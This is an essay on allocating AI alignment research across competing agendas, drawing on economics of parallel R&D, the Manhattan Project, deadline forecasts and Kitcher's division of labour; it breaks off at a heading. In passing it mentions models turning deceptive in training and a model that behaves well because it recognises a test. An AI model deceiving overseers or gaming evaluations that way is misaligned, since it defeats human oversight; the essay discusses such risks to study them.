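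Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques are easy to add to existing training methods: feedback from human raters, feedback from another AI, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three could fail under the same five conditions, which include sudden jumps in capability, models that become deceptive early in training, and tasks where judging an answer is not much easier than producing one. Six of the seven techniques could fail if models generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, but it would probably be much less capable than competing systems for the foreseeable future.

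Dung and Mai concluded that research effort should often go to techniques that fail differently from the leading ones, even if those techniques are less reliable individually. They call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and it doesn't estimate how likely each condition is. That is a serious gap, because a shared weakness matters little if it almost never arises. But it would be surprising if all five shared conditions were unlikely, and iterative alignment, where most people in the field work, relies heavily on this kind of feedback.

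### Covering the assumptions

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an early argument for hedging on these grounds. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Safety researchers want to make future AI systems safe without knowing their design, algorithms or objectives.
2. They therefore have to make assumptions, and different assumptions lead to different work. Researchers who expect future systems to resemble current ones run experiments on current ones. Those who don't are more likely to derive safety properties from first principles or look for safer designs.
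3. More than one set of assumptions is reasonable, so if different teams work under different assumptions, some of them are more likely to be right.
4. Some reasonable assumptions have few people working on them. Krakovna's examples included modular systems, made of many separately trained parts, and less popular learning algorithms.

She concluded that a line of research is worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. By this standard she valued the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which she described as somewhat controversial, because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions. She also encouraged funders to keep bringing in people from different backgrounds, and mentioned the idea of filtering proposals for quality and then choosing among those that pass by lottery.

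The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third depends on who decides what is reasonable, because covering an assumption that has a one in a thousand chance of being true gains the field almost nothing. The conclusion also needs two unlisted premises. One is that a single success would help a lot, since a plan that needs every part to work gains little from rival approaches. The other is that a small group can make progress on its own, which is doubtful for an agenda that needs a critical mass of researchers.

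Krakovna, for example, wanted people to work both on specifying an AI's objective directly and on learning it from human feedback, which researchers had just used to teach a simulated agent to do a backflip. Learning from feedback has since become a standard step in training language models. It helped that somebody was already working on it in 2017, although nobody knows yet whether it will align much more capable systems.

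A different objection is that researchers' own judgement may be a better guide than coverage. In an AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, said that people tend to converge on similar views the longer they stay in the field. He said that he, Scott Garrabrant of MIRI and Paul Christiano of ARC had started from very different directions and had all ended up working on what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. If so, a funder who moved one of them to other work for variety would be overruling three experts who agree.

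Agreement of this kind can be strong evidence. Suppose three researchers are choosing between two problems, and each has a 70 per cent chance of picking the more promising one, independently of the others. If all three pick the same problem, the probability that it is the better choice is 93 per cent. If two of them merely followed the third, the probability is still 70 per cent. People in a small field read each other's work and talk to each other, so the true probability is presumably somewhere in between. Late results make it harder to judge how much the agreement is worth, because researchers may converge as they learn what matters or as they absorb their colleagues' tastes, and there are no results yet to show which has happened.

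Even real convergence on an agenda doesn't determine how many people should work on it, because a field can gain by staffing its second-best agenda too. Researchers can also agree about the problem and still hedge across methods, which seems the most sensible response to Wentworth's example.

### Betting on rare, very large successes

Some agendas may be worth far more than others if they succeed. Karnofsky (2016) used this possibility in *Hits-based giving* to explain why Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, was willing to support work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail. A $1 million grant with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths has the same expected value as one certain to prevent 500. He suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of what philanthropy achieves. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which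 many people credit with starting the Green Revolution. He acknowledged that such examples may suffer from survivorship bias.

Karnofsky's argument favours commitment in some respects. A funder looking for hits shouldn't insist on strong evidence or expert consensus, because ideas that have them usually have other funders too. It should also let a few well-informed people decide, since a compromise among many will probably be defensible but is unlikely to be extraordinary. But he expected many failures for every success, so a funder still needs to make many bets.

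How much such a funder should concentrate its money depends on whether it can tell in advance which agendas would be most valuable if they succeeded. Suppose ten agendas each have a 10 per cent chance of success, and success is worth 100 for one of them and 1 for each of the others. The valuable one has an expected value of 10, and the other nine together have 0.9. A funder who can identify the valuable one should put nearly everything into it until more money stops helping, but a funder who can't has to support all ten or risk leaving out the only one that matters much.

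Venture capitalists can start with small stakes and add money to the companies that do well. Alignment funders have less evidence of which projects are doing well. Manifund gives individuals budgets to distribute as grants, and its *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes $143,000 in grants that helped start Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution. Manifund estimates that this stake has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on such grants in total. But this growth measures how much money later funders were willing to provide. It is a reasonable sign that informed people think well of the research, but it is not yet evidence that the research makes AI safer.

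Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave Resolution the $160 million. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) presents the grant as an example of betting big where conviction is high, in a year when the funder expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety work. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. The funder can check both long before any of the research can be judged.

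Coefficient Giving has thus made a large bet on Resolution, which hedges across several research agendas. Resolution describes these as bets that could all fail, and says any one that succeeded would provide more confidence in alignment. But the agendas are less independent than their subjects suggest, because they share the assumption that research can be automated in time, which Resolution relies on heavily and is not confident about. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has spread its money more widely, with 60 first grants from an international programme that now has £27 million. Whether that is the better hedge depends on how many different assumptions the 60 projects make.

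### Why rivals choose similar projects

Dasgupta and Maskin showed why competing researchers provide too little variety, even though each would like to succeed where the others fail. In their model, two research units each choose a project from a range, and the more similar the projects, the more correlated their results. Unusual projects cost more. Society benefits from the better result, but the unit that produces it takes the whole reward.

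When a unit moves away from its rival, the rival becomes more likely to succeed when the unit fails. Society benefits from this but the unit doesn't, so each unit ignores the benefit and the two stay too close together. Dasgupta and Maskin reached the same conclusion in a version where projects either succeed or fail and two successful units each get a reward, as long as the reward for succeeding alone is larger.

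In a simplified example with invented numbers, two laboratories work on a popular approach with a 30 per cent chance of success. They succeed or fail together, and if both succeed they split the prize equally, so each can expect 15 per cent of its value. An independent approach has a 15 per cent chance of success. If one laboratory switched to it, the chance that at least one succeeds would rise from 30 to 40.5 per cent. But the laboratory that switched could expect only 12.75 per cent of the prize, while the one that stayed could expect 27.75 per cent, so each would rather the other switched.

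Dasgupta and Maskin applied their result to academics, who in their view "work on projects which are far too similar". They allowed that a single project is best when increasing returns to scale outweigh the benefit of diversifying. But in a later model of competing firms, *The road not taken*, the variety of approaches can be too low, too high or exactly right, depending on the conditions.

Their model also assumes that somebody eventually succeeds and collects the prize. Alignment researchers, however, receive most of their rewards, such as publications, jobs and grants, well before anyone knows whether their research worked. If the people who give out these rewards work on the popular agendas themselves, the pressure to choose similar research could be stronger than in the model. According to Resolution, most safety research at AI companies has collapsed into too few bets, more because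 of the pull of urgent work than because of rivalry.

A funder can counteract the bias by paying people to switch. In the example, the laboratory that switches loses 2.25 per cent of the prize's value, and compensating it for that loss would raise the chance that somebody succeeds by 10.5 percentage points.

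## Parallel or sequential work under a deadline

A funder that wants to support several agendas can start them all at once, or it can start one and turn to the next only if the first fails. Working in sequence saves money whenever an early attempt succeeds, but it takes longer, and after some date an alignment result will be too late to use. Economists first worked on this choice in the 1950s, for an air force that also needed results quickly.

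### What a second prototype buys

Nelson (1959) argued in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that it can be efficient to run rival projects side by side through the early, cheap stages of development and then drop the losers. He wrote the paper at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. The case for parallel projects is clearest when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, is very unsure which design is best, and can build a prototype for little compared with the cost of the finished system.

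In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, the economist Scherer (2011) goes through a worked example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and shows whether the design is good or poor. A good design takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish, while a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40 per cent chance of being good. The Air Force finishes only one design, choosing a good one if it has any.

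Scherer objected that Nelson had compared only building different numbers of prototypes at the same time. The Air Force could also build one, shelve it if it turned out poor, and then build another. The table adds this option, with at most three prototypes. The last column counts each month of delay as a cost of $1 million, as Nelson did.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
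|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90m | 58 months | $148m |
| Two at once | $88m | 51 months | $139m |
| Three at once | $91m | 46 months | $137m |
| Four at once | $96m | 44 months | $140m |
| Up to three in turn | $80m | 66 months | $146m |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one, and three are best at the cost Nelson assigns to delay. Trying designs in turn costs the least but takes the longest. It becomes the best choice if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

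The second prototype pays for itself because of what the test flight reveals. It costs $10 million and lowers the chance of having to finish a poor design from 60 to 36 per cent, which saves $12 million and about seven months. If the test identified the type of design correctly only 70 per cent of the time, the second prototype would save about $5 million and three months, and would not be worth building. If the test revealed nothing, the $10 million would be wasted.

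Nelson's fighters all fly eventually, whereas an alignment agenda can fail completely. A second agenda can therefore be worth funding even without early information, but it costs far more than it would with that information. Suppose an agenda costs $10 million to explore and another $90 million to complete, and a funder wants to cover three of them. If exploration shows which one is sound, the funder pays $30 million to explore all three and $90 million to complete the best, for a total of $120 million. If exploration shows nothing, the funder has to complete all three for $300 million. Alignment researchers do get early results, such as the high scores from deliberative alignment, but a funder can't decide which agenda to drop from a result that fits both success and failure.

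### Several rounds of several attempts

Most real research programmes mix the two approaches, running a few attempts in parallel and more later if those fail. In 1966, Scherer calculated the cheapest way to reach a 95 per cent chance of success in six periods when each attempt has a 5 per cent chance. The plan starts with 6 attempts and, as long as none has succeeded, continues with 7, 8, 10, 12 and finally 17. Starting small makes sense because an early success saves the cost of all later attempts, and that saving shrinks to nothing by the last period.

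In his 2011 calculations, each attempt takes a year, costs $1,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of success, and a success earns $25,000 a year until year 25. If all the attempts had to run in the first year, the most profitable number was 108, with a 66 per cent chance of at least one success. With two yearly rounds, the most profitable number rose to 174 if none succeeded in the first round, and the chance of success rose to 83 per cent. With four rounds, the chance was 93 per cent. But most of the gain in profit came from the second round, and the third and fourth added little.

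Scherer also listed conditions that shift the balance. Working in sequence is favored if researchers learn from a failed attempt how to do the next one better. Parallel work has more to offer if the teams help each other or a second success is also valuable. Above all, the more a success is worth per year, the more attempts should run at once.

If these results carry over to alignment, a field can get most of the benefit of working in sequence from two rounds of research, even if feedback is slow. There is time for two rounds as long as each round's results take no more than half of the time left to arrive.

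### Six attempts in ten years

Suppose a field has ten years and the resources for six attempts at a problem, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of success. If it makes all six, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 per cent. To finish all six in time, it may have to start several before the first result arrives, and how many depends on how long each attempt takes to produce a result.

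| Payoff lag | Schedule | Chance of success | Attempts used on average | Chance if tried one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | One at a time | 74% | 3.7 | 74% |
| 5 years | Two rounds of three | 74% | 4.5 | 36% |
| 10 years | All six at once | 74% | 6 | 20% |

Late feedback makes parallel attempts more necessary, as the last column shows. With a one-year lag, the field can put everyone on one attempt at a time and lose nothing, but with a ten-year lag the same approach leaves it with a 20 per cent chance of success. Parallel work also takes more team-years when feedback is late, because the field can no longer stop when something works. If each team has to keep working through the whole lag, the table understates this difference, and the three schedules use about 4, 23 and 60 team-years.

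Learning from failure widens the gap. If every failure the field has already seen raises the chance of each later attempt by 5 percentage points, the chance of success becomes 91 per cent with a one-year lag and 86 per cent with a five-year lag. With a ten-year lag it stays at 74 per cent, because all the lessons arrive together at the end. (All these figures assume that the attempts don't share a weakness.)

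The two-round schedule is also vulnerable to an earlier deadline. If the deadline arrives after nine years instead of ten, the second round finishes too late and the chance of success falls to 49 per cent. Starting all six attempts at the beginning would still give a 74 per cent chance, so an uncertain deadline is a reason to start more of them early.

### The value of being able to switch

Supporting a small group on a second agenda gives a funder the option to expand that agenda if the main one fails, without committing the funder to do so.

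For example, suppose the deadline is ten years away, and the main agenda has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, with its result known after five years. If it fails, a backup would have a 30 per cent chance of succeeding, provided there is time to finish it. The backup takes four years if a trained group already exists and six if the funder has to start from nothing. With the group, the overall chance is 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 65 per cent. Without it, the backup would miss the deadline, so the chance stays at 50 per cent. But if the main agenda's result comes after seven years, the backup can't finish in time even with a trained group, so the option to expand it adds nothing to the overall chance.

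*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) traces this way of thinking to RAND. Klein and Meckling, who preceded Nelson there, contrasted a "Mr. Optimizer", who picks the best design at the outset, with a "Mr. Skeptic", who commits money in stages and reviews what he knows before each one. They thought Mr. Skeptic would do better in research and development. His method assumes that there is new information at each review. RAND's economists also concluded that the value of extra parallel attempts usually falls quickly after three or four.

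### The Manhattan Project

The standard example of the parallel approach is the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. In 1942 nobody knew how to produce enough fissile material, the uranium-235 or plutonium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. According to Scherer, the authorities initially backed five methods, each expected to cost about $100 million. The ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the two favourites in December 1941, but the authorities cancelled its production plant eleven months later. James Conant, one of the programme's scientific leaders, warned that anyone who dropped some of the methods at that stage might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

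Los Alamos also worked on several bomb designs. Its first priority was the gun design, which fires one piece of fissile material into another. As a backup, a small group worked on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core. An even smaller group studied a fusion bomb, which nobody expected to be ready during the war.

By mid-1944 this plan had failed in two places, as Lenfle describes. None of the plants was enriching uranium enough. In April, Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor, which fissioned spontaneously at five times the rate of the earlier material. The chain reaction in a plutonium gun would therefore start before the two pieces met, and the bomb would fizzle. By July the project's leaders had concluded that the plutonium gun would never work. This left them with no working design for a plutonium bomb and too little enriched uranium for the bomb they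 did know how to design.

Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, reorganised the laboratory in two weeks and moved most of its people to implosion, which was possible partly because a backup group had been working on it since 1943 and had made important progress. He also asked that, for the next month, the plutonium gun work be kept in a state where it could be resumed with no more than a month's delay, in case the new measurements were wrong. On the uranium side, the project added thermal diffusion, a method it had discarded at the start. Engineers then ran three of the rival processes in series, feeding slightly enriched uranium from one plant into the next. The uranium gun destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, and an implosion bomb destroyed Nagasaki three days later.

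Lenfle argues that economists had described the parallel approach too narrowly, as a race in which managers wait and then choose. In the Manhattan Project, managers also combined competing approaches, added new ones and moved people between them. A hedge in alignment research seems to need somebody with the authority and knowledge to rearrange it in this way, which a field of independent organisations and funders mostly lacks.

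The project also had feedback that alignment researchers lack. Chemists could measure how much uranium-235 a plant produced. One sample of plutonium ruled out a design within about three months, and the scientists could set off a complete implosion bomb in the desert before anyone relied on one. An alignment researcher has no sample of the future system to measure, and a model that behaves well in a full-scale trial may have recognised that it was being tested. The uranium processes were also easy to combine because they all produced the same substance, whereas alignment agendas produce theorems, training methods and tests that may not fit together.

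The case is famous because it succeeded, and the project had almost unlimited money, so it can't show how often such a strategy works. Its deadline was also partly imaginary. American leaders feared that Germany would build the bomb first, but Gosling (2010) reports in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, that German scientists were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at its beginning. The Allies didn't learn how little progress Germany had made until 1944. Their hurry was reasonable given what they knew in 1942, but they paid for speed to beat a rival that was making little progress.

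### When nobody knows the deadline

Alignment researchers don't know their deadline either. A simple way to model this is with a constant hazard, meaning that the deadline has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived yet. If the median deadline is m years away, an agenda with a lag of L years has a 0.5^(L/m) chance of finishing in time. Multiplying this by the agenda's own chance of success gives the chance of a useful result.

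In an invented example, agenda A has a 10 per cent chance of success and a lag of 3 years, while agenda B has a 40 per cent chance and a lag of 12 years.

| Median deadline | A: 10%, 3 years | B: 40%, 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.25% | 0.01% |
| 3 years | 5% | 2.5% |
| 6 years | 7% | 10% |
| 20 years | 9% | 26% |

B is four times as likely to work, which offsets two halvings, so B is the better choice if its lag exceeds A's by less than twice the median deadline. With a gap of nine years, the two agendas tie at a median of 4.5 years.

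Under the same rule, a field should sometimes continue an agenda it would not start now. At a median of three years, A is the better agenda to start. But a team that has already spent three years on B has only nine to go, and its chance of a useful result has risen to 5 per cent, the same as a fresh start on A. After that it should stay with B, even without new evidence that B is promising. A funder that compares agendas as if they all started today will abandon long projects too readily.

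If the field can fully staff both agendas and they are independent, it has a 16 per cent chance of a useful result with a median deadline of six years, compared with 10 per cent for B alone. With a median deadline of three years, the chance is 7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for A alone. Pursuing agendas with different lags hedges against the deadline as well as against failure, because A can succeed when the deadline arrives before B produces a result.

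Forecasts published in 2026 differ enough to matter here. Several are based on the "time horizon" measure used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early in the year, gave a median of about three years to AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability. It also predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. In January, a METR researcher expected time horizons on software tasks to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that a new model had already reached about 12 hours, though this estimate was very noisy, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. She called her own forecast much too conservative.

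By November some forecasters had much shorter timelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that full recursive self-improvement was possibly less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. At that point, AI systems would do the research that produces their successors. He also cited Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that AI research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also shortened his timelines but was less sure what would follow, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might still hold back automated researchers.

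These people are extrapolating from the same recent trends, so they are probably not a fair sample of opinion. They are also predicting different events, none of which is quite the deadline. Developers might still have time to use an alignment result after AI research is automated, or they might need it well before then to build it into their systems. Median deadlines of one year and six years are both defensible on this evidence, and a one-year median would rule out almost all work with a long lag.

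### Whether AI labour shortens the lag

Long-lag agendas could become competitive again if AI systems did much of the work. In the example with a median deadline of three years, halving B's lag to six years raises its chance of a useful result from 2.5 to 10 per cent, twice A's. A lag of nine years would be enough for B to match A.

This argument depends on how much of the lag is work, such as proving theorems and running experiments, and how much is waiting for evidence that doesn't exist yet. If B's 12 years are 8 years of work and 4 of waiting, AI labour that makes the work four times as fast cuts the lag to 6 years. If they are 4 years of work and 8 of waiting, the same speed-up cuts it only to 9, and B merely ties.

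The best evidence that AI can do alignment research comes from problems where results come quickly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, received a score and shared the result with the others. Their methods reduced all ten failures, and the best of them also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

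Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

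The agents' scores also had no visible relation to how widely they searched. Their range of ideas stayed roughly flat or narrowed slightly while their scores kept rising. This fits the example of the six attempts. When a result takes half an hour, researchers can improve one idea step by step and switch to another when it stops working, so they have little need for breadth at the start.

But Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public benchmarks already measure them. They contrast these failures with problems where people cannot easily tell whether a solution works, such as supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Their results therefore show that AI can speed up agendas like A. If A's lag falls from 3 years to 1.5 and B's stays at 12, A's figure at a median of three years rises from 5 to 7 per cent, while B's stays at 2.5. AI labour of this kind would push a field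 further towards work with quick results.

METR found a similar division in AI research more generally. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that this progress is getting harder to measure. But the models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. This is much harder for tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes a long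 time to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also notes that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify.

Mathematics is the most promising area for AI to speed up research agendas with long lags. AI systems now prove theorems at the research frontier, and a computer can quickly check a proof written in formal language, so nobody has to trust its author. Small theoretical groups such as ARC and CORAL could save years if AI did most of their mathematics. However, a proof checker confirms only that a theorem follows from its assumptions. Researchers still have to find out whether those assumptions hold for a real neural network, and that step may cause most of the delay.

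Measured speed-ups are large enough to matter, at least for the work itself. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, each with help from one of two randomly assigned AI models. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on one task with an easily measured result, and it compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI. Still, B needed a speed-up of only a third to catch up with A, if the speed-up applied to the whole lag.

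AI labour also brings the deadline closer. According to Mowshowitz's summary of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

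Suppose AI labour halves everything, so that A takes 1.5 years, B takes 6 and the median deadline is 1.5 years away. The chances are still 5 per cent for A and 2.5 per cent for B, because they depend on the ratio of lag to deadline, which a general speed-up does not change. B becomes the better choice again only if AI shortens its lag by a larger factor than it shortens the time available. The evidence from 2026 suggests, if anything, the opposite, since AI has helped most with work whose results people can check quickly, and that includes much of the work on capabilities.

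### Whether to wait for better researchers

If AI will soon make alignment research much more productive, a field might also do better to save its effort for later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines this with a model of a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI more capable and making it safer. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, and each addition lowers the risk from every later system by the same proportion. The scenario covers 18 months, from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Without extra safety measures, the chance of catastrophe in this scenario is 75 per cent.

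The company can pause capability research once, for 12 months, and move that computing power into safety. A month of pause is worth taking if

m × A > w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the total risk still ahead and w is the monthly risk from the system that already exists. Both sides of the comparison favour pausing early. More risk lies ahead at the beginning, and the existing system is less dangerous.

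In the basic scenario, pausing at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent, and no later date does better. Gan then changed the two assumptions that could favour waiting. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, the best time to pause is still the start. If half of the early knowledge stops being useful as systems grow more capable, the best time moves to about two months in, with almost no gain. If both are true, it moves to about nine months in, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 27 per cent instead of 30.

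Having better researchers later is therefore a reason to wait only if early work also goes out of date. Alignment researchers disagree about this because they disagree about how much they can learn from current models about far more capable ones. Even if they can learn little, waiting gains only 3 percentage points in this scenario. The numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present them as estimates.

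A companion paper, Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), reaches a similar result for a company that diverts computing power from its customers to safety research. The ratio of safety computing to customer computing should be highest at the start and then decline. This would reverse only if the productivity of safety research rose more than about threefold over the period. Gan also found that a regulator loses little by fixing the shares before knowing how well safety research works, unless that research also makes the systems more capable.

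Both models treat safety research as a single activity that provides protection in the month it is done. A payoff lag strengthens the case for starting early, because work begun late in the 18 months might not produce anything before they end. But the models can't show which agenda to start with. At that speed, an agenda with a 12-year lag would need a head start of more than ten years.

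## Committed researchers in a diversified field

A field can hedge even if every researcher in it commits to a single agenda, as long as they don't all choose the same one. But if everyone agrees about which agenda is best, a sensible researcher seems to have no reason to spend ten years on a different one.

### What suits each scientist and what suits the field

Kitcher illustrated the problem with an imaginary day in the history of chemistry. In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe favoured the phlogiston theory, and by 1804 it had been abandoned, so the balance of evidence must have tipped at some point towards Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. Suppose it tipped at noon on 23 April 1787, when one of Lavoisier's experiments lowered the old theory's degree of confirmation from 0.51 to 0.49. Rational chemists would all have worked on phlogiston that morning and all have followed Lavoisier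 as soon as the news reached them. Each would have made the right choice throughout, but at every moment the whole community would have ignored a theory with a nearly even chance of being true.

Real chemists were slower to abandon phlogiston, and a handful, including Joseph Priestley, were still trying to revive it in the 1790s. The historian Thomas Kuhn thought Priestley was probably unreasonable to persist for so long, but Kitcher didn't think it was bad for chemistry that someone gave the old theory every chance.

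His other example turned out differently. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift required impossibly large forces. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory, and it turned out to be broadly right. Kitcher pointed out that if it was equally reasonable to accept or reject drift, far more geologists should have worked on it. If the objections were as strong as they looked, a small minority was about right, but du Toit's choice was irrational, even though it happened to be good for geology.

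Neither case shows how much persistence achieved. The evidence that convinced geologists of continental drift came largely from the sea floor in the 1960s, and they might have accepted the theory without du Toit. People also remember du Toit because he was right, so a fair estimate of the value of stubborn minorities would have to include all the researchers who, like Priestley, persisted and were wrong.

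### Believing one theory and working on another

One reply is that scientists can pursue a theory or method, meaning work on it, without thinking it the most likely to be right. AI control researchers, for example, can prepare for hostile models without believing that any current model is hostile. Similarly, every chemist could have believed Lavoisier while some kept working on phlogiston theory.

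Kitcher thought this distinction was not enough to solve the problem. Someone who believes the better-supported theory presumably does so because they want to believe what is true, and for the same reason they should work on that theory, since research built on a false theory tends to produce more falsehoods. Working on the weaker theory makes sense only for someone who considers what everyone else is doing and wants the community to find the truth, whoever finds it. Kitcher called this an "altruistic ideal of rationality" and doubted that real scientists would live up to it.

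Alignment researchers may come closer to the ideal than most researchers, because many of them joined the field to get a problem solved and don't much mind who solves it. They still need to know what everyone else is working on. They also have to stay motivated for years on an agenda they expect to fail, which is probably harder than Kitcher suggests.

Another objection is that the conflict between individual and group rationality depends partly on a double standard. The lecture slides *Communication and Diversity* (2014) point out that models of this kind judge individuals by whether they do what looks best on the evidence, but judge the group by whether it reliably reaches the right answer. An individual who always did what looked best might also fail to reach the right answer reliably. The slides add that individual and group rationality can still conflict when both are judged by reliability,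 at least on some ways of making the question precise.

### How the pursuit of credit spreads people out

Kitcher contrasted the chemists who all chose crystallography with ruthless egoists in a neighbouring country. There, whoever discovers the structure of the molecule wins a coveted prize, and everyone who works on the successful method has the same chance of being that person. Joining a method is therefore like buying a lottery ticket. If n people work on it, each person's chance of winning the prize is

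p(n)/n

or the method's chance of success divided by the number of people on it. As the favourite becomes crowded, each ticket is worth less, and people start to move to the rival. They stop when nobody can gain by switching.

In the earlier example with 100 workers, ceilings of 60 and 20 per cent and k = 0.05, they stop with 85 people on the favourite and 15 on the rival. Each person then has about a 0.7 per cent chance of the prize, whichever method they are on. The chance that somebody succeeds is about 70 per cent, compared with 60 per cent when the high-minded chemists all choose the better method and 74 per cent with the best split, 61 to 39.

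The egoists crowd the favourite because they choose by their own chance of winning the prize, which can be much larger than what they add to the method's chance of success. The 85th person on the favourite has the same 0.7 per cent chance of winning as everyone else there, but raises the method's chance of success by only 0.04 percentage points. A 16th person on the rival would raise its chance by 0.46 points, more than ten times as much. A funder who wanted the best split, 61 to 39, would have to make up what each person on the rival gives up by not switching, which is about half a per cent of the prize each, or roughly a fifth of the prize for all 39.

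How well credit works depends on the return function. The table again uses Kitcher's assumption that only one of the methods can succeed.

| Return function | Best split | Chance | Where credit-seekers settle | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing, k = 0.05 | 61 to 39 | 74% | 85 to 15 | 70% |
| Diminishing, k = 0.01 | Everyone on the favourite | 38% | Everyone on the favourite | 38% |
| S-shaped, 20 workers saturate | At least 20 on each | 80% | 75 to 25 if a group moves first | 80% |
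| S-shaped, 50 workers saturate | 50 to 50 | 80% | Everyone on the favourite | 60% |

If a method needs 20 people to reach its ceiling, no one will switch to it from the favourite on their own. Five people who switch together do slightly better than if they had stayed, and others then follow until 25 have moved. The head of a small laboratory could start this shift, as Kitcher suggested.

If a method needs 50 people, no group of any size can improve its members' chances of credit by leaving the favourite. Even if a funder set up the ideal split of 50 to 50, credit would not maintain it, because each person on the rival would have a 0.4 per cent chance of the prize and could nearly triple it by returning to the favourite. Agendas that need large teams and a lot of computing power look most like this case, so a field can't expect ambition alone to produce a second such agenda.

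Scientists actually give credit by the priority rule, which is close to Kitcher's lottery. The first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, however close the others were. Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science, argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that the rule divides effort among research programmes in the way that benefits society most. The rule suits problems where a second success adds little, because it gives little or no credit for one.

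Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, later examined how the rule might fail. If all goes well, scientists explore new ideas that might be fruitful, ignore unpromising ones and stop joining fashionable ones that already have too many people, but they may not do this if they dislike risk. Weisberg (2013), in *Modeling herding behavior and its risks*, simulated communities whose members avoid risky research, and found that herding was surprisingly hard to eliminate. Paying scientists to take risks, as the US National Science Foundation had recently proposed, had a small but significant effect on the community's progress.

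Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, made a more basic objection. They considered how news spreads among scientists and argued that the priority rule is not a device for dividing labour at all. If credit goes to the person whose result colleagues hear about first, a well-connected scientist is more likely to get it than an obscure one using the same method. A poorly connected researcher then has less reason to risk joining a small rival programme.

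### Credit when the verdict comes late

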